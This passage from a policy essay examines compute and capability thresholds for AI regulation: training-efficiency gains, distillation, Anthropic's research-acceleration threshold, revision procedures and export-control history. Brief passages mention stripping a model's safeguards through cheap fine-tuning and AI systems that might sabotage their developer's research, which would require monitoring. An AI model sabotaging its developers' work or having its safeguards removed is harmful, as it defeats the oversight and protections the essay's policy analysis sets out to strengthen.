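These figures are not forecasts of how many models each law will cover, because a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe is outside the AI Act, while a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may come under it. Kumar and Manning expect the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to stay at around 14 to 16 a year, because that cutoff, unlike a fixed threshold, rises as the largest run grows.

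It is hard to tell whether the forecast for 2027 is on course, because developers publish less about training than they used to. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run. Epoch has to infer many models' training compute from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It listed 33 models as reaching 10²⁵ and found 22 more that were probably below that level but that it could not rule out. In one close case, the developer of Inflection-2.5 said the model used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴, but Epoch counted it at 10²⁵ because it outperformed an earlier model trained with that much compute.

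There is enough hardware for many more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the largest known data center has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s. At 40 percent of its theoretical peak speed, it could perform 10²⁵ operations in under five hours and 10²⁶ in about two days. Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. The Stanford study's lower bound for computers doubled about every 24 months, so an AI threshold falls behind the largest systems more than four times as fast.

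Falling chip prices also let smaller companies cross the training-compute threshold. According to Epoch, chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $32 million in 2026.

### The same ability for less compute

More efficient training erodes these thresholds in the opposite direction, as it does the data center limit, by letting capable models fall below them. If better algorithms and data make training *g* times as efficient each year, an ability that once took *C* operations to train takes *C* / *g*ᵗ after *t* years. If efficiency triples each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, three years later. A new model below every threshold in the table could then match an older one that was above them all.

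The best current estimate of the gain is higher but very uncertain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho puts the gain at about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2 and 50 times.

| Gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
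| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 12 months |
| 50 times | 8 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The rate in the last row can't hold for three years. Four or five A100 chips could perform 8 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, and nobody expects to train a frontier model with so little compute. A 50-fold gain might still be possible for a few months or for particular abilities.

Other estimates fall on both sides of Ho's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly 3 to 4× per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models on a common scale of ability and finds about 9× per year among the most efficient ones, with a range of 3 to 40×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how quickly the minimum compute used to reach a given score falls. Its high figure rests on subjective weights for the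 different scores, but it measures how soon someone can reproduce an existing ability by any method, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, gives a figure near the low end. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and implies an efficiency gain of nearly 3 times a year. V3 was also the better model, so the true gain was larger. Only GPT-4 exceeds the EU threshold, although a regulator worried about misuse would have more reason to examine V3.

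*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest reason to doubt the fast estimates. An earlier study had found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and replaced its improvements with older methods one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Most reduced the training compute needed by less than a factor of two. After adding other innovations from the literature, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times for small models, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

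Much of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. The researchers compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced. Transformers needed about an eighth of the compute that LSTMs did to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. A developer with few chips therefore benefits much less from better algorithms than a large company does.

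This helps the thresholds less than it may seem to. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way to modern ones. Their results suggest that hobbyists won't catch up as quickly as the headline rates imply. But a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations is still enormous, and a company that can afford one gets most of the benefit of scale while staying below the EU threshold. Ho also thinks that much recent progress came from better training data, which the experiments didn't test.

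### What the count leaves out

A training total also misses some of what makes a model capable, such as reasoning at run time. A model can work through a problem at length before it answers, or produce many answers and choose the best, and none of this computing counts as training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a user could in this way make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it, but adds that an older model given 100,000 times as much run-time computing may be unable to use most of it. Counting run-time computing would be difficult because the total would depend on each user, so the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

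Later training is easier to count, but lawmakers and researchers have disagreed about whether to count it. After the main run, called pre-training, developers train a model further to follow instructions or solve problems. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. The later stages usually took around 1 percent as much compute, although they and other enhancements could match the improvement from using 5 to 20 times more compute in pre-training. The EU and California count later training as well.

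The development of GPT-5 supports the broader count, because a rule that covered only pre-training would have missed the later training that OpenAI was expanding. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on later training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier releases, it would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

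Even the broader count misses most changes that other companies make to a model. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. A company could remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it and remain far below the limit.

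Distillation may be the largest gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and normally counts only the student's training. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 percent of the compute. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 10²⁶ operations, the student would need 3 × 10²⁴. DistilBERT was a small model for simple language tasks, so the ratio may be much worse for difficult reasoning.

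Lawmakers can explicitly include distilled models in a law. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The EU relies on a more general safeguard. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the EU can classify a distilled model by its benchmark results instead of its training compute. The Commission then has to notice the model and test it, which a simple threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

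### How the complaint has changed since the 1990s

Computer companies in the 1990s mostly complained that the thresholds covered harmless machines, while critics of the AI thresholds worry more about dangerous models below them. This is partly because few people cross an AI threshold by accident. Crossing one takes a training run that costs millions of dollars, whereas an office in the 1990s could buy a fast desktop computer without knowing that it needed an export license.

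AI training-compute thresholds also cover far fewer cases than the computer export thresholds did. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, whereas the United States approved more than 4,000 computer exports above the notification level in less than two years. A company whose model exceeds an AI threshold can still sell it, so the company has less reason to oppose the rule than a computer maker that might lose a customer.

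Some harmless models do exceed the threshold. Epoch's list includes the video generators Sora and Veo 2, which have little to do with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and Kumar and Manning were unsure whether the AI Act would treat such systems as general-purpose models. If the median forecasts are right, this complaint will become more common by 2028. For now, the greater problem is that training compute can rank a weaker model above a stronger one, as it does with GPT-4 and V3. MTOPS ratings had faults, but they were nearly always higher for newer, better computers.

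### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses. Training compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with its abilities, which correlate with the risk it poses. Each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy". They would use it only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine what safeguards a model needs. The EU similarly requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, though the number of users is an imperfect measure of how harmful a platform is.

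Proponents of compute thresholds argue that no other measure works as early or as cheaply. A developer knows the approximate figure before training begins, while an evaluation needs a finished model. A cloud company can also check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute as a filter to apply before thresholds based on capabilities or estimated risk, not as a replacement for them.

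Hooker thinks the proxy is too unreliable even for that, because small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters. Comparing parameters overstates her case, because Llama-3 8B trained on far more text and its training compute was about a fifth of Falcon's. The model trained with less compute still did better, but both were well below 10²⁵, so the filter would not have flagged either.

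She also argues that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will emerge at which scale, so officials can't know whether they have chosen the right threshold. Heim and Koessler agree that the right level is uncertain. They reply that a badly set threshold does less harm if crossing it triggers an evaluation rather than a ban, which seems right as long as governments don't move from evaluations to bans. The other harms Hooker cites, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, occur in models of every size. Heim and Koessler would cover those with rules that apply regardless of compute.

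Hooker's point about measurement has held up better. Early policies did not specify which operations to count, and she expected companies to exploit this. Heim and Koessler thought such details hardly mattered when training compute was growing fourfold a year. That is true for a model at ten times the threshold, but the details do matter for one close to it, such as Inflection-2.5. The EU's 2025 guidelines settled some of the questions about what to count. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere, the AI company whose research arm Hooker led, also called for clearer counting rules. Cohere sells language models, so it has a stake in which models regulators examine.

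Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds by observing that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute", but GPT-5 broke that pattern within OpenAI. A threshold can still work without ranking models correctly, as long as dangerous models are above it when they first appear. The largest developers now train with so much compute that their main models will probably stay above 10²⁵ FLOP even if they use compute more efficiently.

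How soon developers can reproduce a dangerous ability below the threshold depends on how fast training efficiency improves. Suppose the ability first appeared in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as many as Grok 4 used. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, another developer could reproduce it with less than 10²⁵ operations after about 20 months. If efficiency improved threefold each year, that would take about three and a half years. Distillation could shorten either period. Governments would have that long to test the first model and prepare for the ability to spread. After that, they could no longer assume that a model below the threshold lacked it.

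## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies

Several AI developers base their safety rules on what a model can do, because a weaker model can use more training compute than a stronger one. A capability threshold is an ability that the developer has said will trigger stricter safeguards, such as tighter security or filters on dangerous requests. A model that gains this ability using a tenth of the usual compute may fall below a compute threshold, but it still meets the capability threshold. Developers also shouldn't need to raise the capability threshold as technology improves, because helping someone make a chemical weapon doesn't become less dangerous over time.

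Developers have changed these thresholds often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

### What the thresholds say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four capability thresholds. The lowest covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage a major AI company's work. The highest covers AI that automates research, and one way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

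OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI defines a Critical capability as one that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Google DeepMind has a similar policy based on "critical capability levels".

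An exporter could calculate a computer's rating from its hardware, but a developer has to build a model, test it and interpret the results to judge whether it significantly helps a weapon maker. A threshold's wording can also leave out some dangerous capabilities. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and objects that it requires "automating", since a model might make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them.

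### Compared with what

A threshold for added danger needs a baseline. Suppose a team has a 2 percent chance of making a weapon with the AI tools of 2023, 8 percent with today's models and 9 percent with a new one. The new model more than quadruples the team's chances compared with 2023 but adds one percentage point compared with today. If every developer used the models already available at the time as the baseline, a series of small improvements could make the weapon easy to build without any single model crossing the threshold.

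Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for its threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The company considers whether a model could replace world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would have to recruit without it, for example in a world with only the best models of 2023.

However, when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with a model, it may also consider how much risk other companies' models already pose, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If this analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors, must approve the risk report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge risks that are significant in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. The company therefore uses a fixed baseline to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, but its response can also depend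 on a baseline that moves with other companies' models.

### When tests stop giving clear answers

Once models pass nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer measure how much more they can do. Anthropic's first policy specified tests in advance, but in October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

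In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than the company would like (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's risk report that month included, as evidence, a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only the report's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

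OpenAI had a similar problem with cybersecurity when, after rating earlier models at the High level, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a newer one. A developer in that position has to decide whether to treat the threshold as crossed, whereas an exporter with a computer rated at 1,437 MTOPS knew that it was below the threshold of 1,500.

### Revisions to the wording

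Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research, and an earlier one for autonomy, several times. The table is based on Anthropic's own record of revisions.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The ability to replicate and adapt autonomously triggers stricter safeguards |
| October 2024 | That ability triggers more testing instead, and models that can significantly advance AI development get a threshold of their own |
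| March 2025 | The research threshold becomes two: automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the whole policy and describes acceleration as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
| April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | The threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if AI makes it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be |

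Anthropic dropped the threshold for entry-level research from its policy after admitting that it was getting hard to rule out that a model had reached it. A model that could do a junior researcher's job would therefore no longer cross the research threshold for that reason alone. The company concedes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. It made the July change because it thought the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and steady progress might continue at the same pace. This reason is coherent, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach.

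In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its safety framework and moved it into its other policies, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The first version of the framework had a Critical threshold for models persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief contrary to their own interests. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and argued that although persuasion needs a response from society, this doesn't excuse OpenAI from acting too.

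A developer can also keep a threshold but change what happens when a model crosses it, as the United States did with missile rules for drones. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

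### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, which has three conditions:

- Progress is, or Anthropic expects it to be, twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best extended period it has seen without such help.
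- Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the pace of AI progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, which together make a 3 × 3 = 9-fold improvement. Fitting two years of progress into one would require a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times more efficient, which normally takes three years.

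Cotra (2026), of METR, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster researchers would have to work to triple the speed of algorithmic progress. In a simple model where labor and experimental compute matter equally, that speed rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much labor. Cotra suggests that the real figure may now be about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. If Anthropic had chosen the productivity reading in April, it would probably have crossed the threshold much earlier.

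In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that exceeding 2 overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July 15 models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

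METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the acceleration and published its findings on November 5. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This main figure comes from a combined index of benchmarks and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

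The threshold of 2 is well inside those ranges, so the published measurements don't establish whether Anthropic had crossed it. Outsiders can't settle the question either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Cotra, who had not seen that evidence, concluded on November 6 that the company had crossed the threshold.

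Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the company based this decision on its overall pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on measurements of its current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model, while the announcement was about where the company's research is heading.

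Allowing for expected progress reduces the lag in revising thresholds. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had missed such an acceleration before. American officials also relied on forecasts when they raised computer thresholds around 2000, but they did so to loosen controls, whereas Anthropic's forecast counted toward stricter safeguards. But nobody outside the company can check Anthropic's forecast. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

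At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, and systematically test its models' behavior. It also plans to have an outside expert review its reports on these measures. None of these plans requires the company to slow down. In the filing, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

### What a competitor changes

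Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safeguards, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument.

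That leaves out what may be the most likely case, in which a competitor with weaker safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but has not committed to it. It argues that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might also adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model.

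These clauses resemble the foreign availability test for exports, except that the company applies the test to its own products. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it has to compare competitors' models and safeguards in its report, but it makes the judgment itself and has a commercial interest in the answer.

### How long a developer can withhold an ability

The 1995 Stanford study examined whether governments could still control who obtained a computer. Open-weight releases set the equivalent limit on control of AI models, because once anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability, other developers achieve much less by withholding that ability.

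Within 21 months of GPT-4's release, anyone could download a better model, DeepSeek's V3. The Stanford researchers had assumed that exports of a new computer would become uncontrollable after a similar period, about two years. The period may be shorter for newer AI models, because more efficient training makes it cheaper to catch up.

V3 was better than GPT-4 overall, but that doesn't show how soon open-weight models catch up in a particular dangerous ability. A developer can gain more time by keeping a model internal, because outsiders then can't distill it by training a smaller model on its outputs.

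If only the first developer restricts its model, the restriction is therefore likely to be temporary. Even a short delay can be valuable in cybersecurity, because software companies could use the restricted model to find and repair flaws before attackers have one as good. A delay would help less against biological weapons, since vaccines and detection systems usually take longer to develop.

AI models differ from exported computers in how easily they can be controlled. A weapons laboratory had to obtain each computer separately, whereas people can copy a published model without limit, and its developer can't recall it. A closed model is easier to control than an exported computer because it stays on machines its developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. That advantage lasts until someone steals the model or publishes an equally capable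 one.

The research threshold is different because much of the danger arises inside the company. If Anthropic's own AI systems might sabotage its work, the company needs to monitor them whether or not a similar model is free to download. Someone who downloads such a model would also need many chips to accelerate AI research with it. The speed at which open-weight models catch up therefore matters less for this threshold, which Anthropic says it has met, than for the weapons thresholds, where a small group with a single copy might do serious harm.

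## Rules for updating a threshold

Anthropic was able to revise its safety policy eight times in under three years because a company can change its own rules whenever it likes. A government usually takes longer to revise a threshold written into law. Lawmakers have tried several procedures for doing so, which differ in how long they take.

### How far a threshold falls behind

Suppose officials set a threshold at the right level, and the performance of ordinary products then doubles every *d* years. If a revision takes *L* years, the threshold will be too low by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) by the time the new value takes effect.

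| Time to revise | Performance doubles every year | Performance doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 180-day wait | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Yearly review | 2 | 1.4 |
| Three-year legislative cycle | 8 | 2.8 |

When one delay follows another, these factors multiply. If performance doubles every year, a yearly review followed by a 180-day wait leaves the threshold behind by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8.

Officials can reduce the largest error by setting the threshold above the current right value. If they expect the right value to double between reviews, they can start at 1.4 times the current one, and the threshold would be too low by a factor of about 1.4 by the next review, rather than 2. American officials did something similar around 2000 when they set computer thresholds from manufacturers' forecasts, but this method depends on the forecasts being right.

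The same procedures look much slower relative to the pace of AI. Epoch AI found that frontier training compute was doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a fixed threshold falls behind the largest training runs by a factor of about 5 in one year and about 120 in three.

The formula gives only the size of the drift. Officials can't use it to determine what the right value was originally or whether the threshold should follow the largest runs.

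### Statutes and scheduled reviews

A threshold is slowest to update when the number is written into a statute. Congress wrote the 1998 computer rules in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and the House was still refusing to repeal them in 2003.

California also requires legislation to change its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the state's technology department must review three definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes for the Legislature to adopt, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Most California statutes take effect on the January 1 after they pass, so even an unopposed recommendation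 would usually take a year to change the number.

According to the California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, which invites public comments until June 1, 2026, the department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them, how easily they can work this out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These last three criteria favor keeping a compute threshold over switching to capability tests.

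*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, expresses doubt that the department can persuade the Legislature often enough. It cites a 16-month doubling time for the efficiency of training algorithms, which is longer than several estimates from Epoch AI and others.

A duty to review a threshold guarantees only that officials look at it. In July 1999 the Clinton administration said it would review its computer thresholds every six months, and it kept roughly to that schedule until it left office in January 2001. The reviews shortened the lag behind technology but did not provide the analysis of military uses that GAO kept asking for. At Wassenaar's yearly meeting, a single objection leaves the old value in force.

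### Delegating the decision

Lawmakers can instead let an agency change the number. Article 51 of the EU AI Act instructs the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations through delegated acts, rules that the Commission adopts itself. The European Parliament and the Council can object, but the change doesn't require a new law.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

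The Commission preferred to keep the threshold question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law. When it proposed that simplification in November 2025, CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated" threshold, according to Euronews (2025). An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

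Meanwhile, the number of models above the threshold was probably growing fast. Kumar and Manning estimated 23 at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found, and their median growth rates imply about 77 by the end of 2026.

Delegation removed the need for a new statute, but an agency still had to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Companies that want fewer obligations have a reason to ask for a higher threshold, while the improvement in training efficiency is a reason to lower it. With reasons on both sides, an agency can easily leave the threshold unchanged.

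### Thresholds tied to what others have

Some thresholds can move without anyone deciding to move them. In January 2025, the United States published an export control on closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would presume approval for close allies and refusal for everyone else, according to the National Law Review. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the control exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The effective threshold could therefore rise as open-weight models improved.

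"Less powerful" here meant trained with less compute. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the control excluded any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. The threshold was in effect 10²⁶ operations or that model's training compute, whichever was larger. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become free to export that day.

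A company could also train an open-weight model further and export the result without a license. The extra training was limited to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total used to train the best open-weight model, whichever was higher, so this limit would have risen too.

The exemption was soundly reasoned, since it turned the foreign availability test into a formula that updated without delay. Its weakness was that it compared models by training compute. DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the compute that Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1, so the best open-weight model may not be the one trained with the most compute. A closed model could be worse than V3 and still need a license because its developer had trained it inefficiently. Exporters also had to find out how much compute a rival's model had used.

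The exemption was never tested in practice. Training Llama 3.1 had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so there was no reason to raise the threshold above 10²⁶ when the rule came out. Four months later, the government announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), has proposed a similar method for chips. In a letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he asked the Commerce Department to allow sales only of chips slightly better than the best China can make at a commercially relevant scale. Officials would use a yearly intelligence assessment to set limits on processing performance, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. His later bill, H.R. 8306, sets the limit at 110 percent of what an adversary can produce, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar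 proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China*.

If Huawei's 910C has a TPP of about 9,500, the bill would allow chips up to roughly 10,450. That is half the limit in the January 2026 rule, and it would exclude the H200. But before the threshold could change, the intelligence agencies would have to decide whether China makes the 910C "at scale", and people with opposite interests would want to influence that decision. Moolenaar's letter cites a forecast of at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025, compared with about 14 million that American companies were deploying.

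### Expiry dates

An expiry date is supposed to force a decision by ending the rule if nobody renews it. Congress put one in the Export Administration Act of 1979, the law behind the American dual-use list. The act lapsed in August 1994 and again, after a short revival, in August 2001. Both times, presidents declared a national emergency and used a different law to keep the regulations in force. Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018.

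The deadline didn't produce a timely review because everyone knew that nobody in government was willing to let all export controls lapse. An expiry date on a single threshold might work better, because officials could more easily accept letting that threshold lapse.

### Naming the product

A government can also control a product by name instead of setting a numerical threshold, as the United States and Japan did with supercomputers in 1984. The Commerce Department did this on June 12, 2026, with two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

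According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It withdrew both models for all users. Two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, after the models had been offline for 18 days.

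The revision lag was therefore close to zero in June, and no developer could have stayed just below a threshold, because none existed. But the legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, and then applied it to all foreign nationals. The letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

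It is also doubtful that answering a user's prompt counts as an export. The user never receives the model's parameters or code, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that access lets foreign companies distill the model. The essay compares this to ordinary software. People can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A legal technology company sued on June 23, a week before the department backed down.

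Naming also creates uncertainty for other companies. A rival with an equally capable model was free to sell it, but had no published standard for judging whether it would get the next letter. The administration has since written a "voluntary framework" for "covered frontier models", which it reportedly finished in early August but did not publish, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders still didn't know in October which models the framework covered. Computer makers complained of the same uncertainty under the unpublished rules of the 1980s.

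### Encryption key lengths

The United States tried several of these procedures for encryption, then largely abandoned the numerical threshold. Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret key, and an eavesdropper without the key can try every possible key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. If computers double in speed every *d* years, the lag formula implies that a fixed key length loses one bit of protection every *d* years.

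From 1992 the American government readily approved exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Software with longer keys was much harder to sell abroad, because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days on a network of workstations, and in January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke one in three and a half hours.

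That month the limit rose to 56 bits, the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which American banks used. To use the higher limit, companies had to commit to building products that would let the authorities recover keys, and the permission was due to end after two years.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys per second, enough to try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. Two months later the Clinton administration announced that it would drop the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. When the expiry date came, officials made the higher limit permanent.

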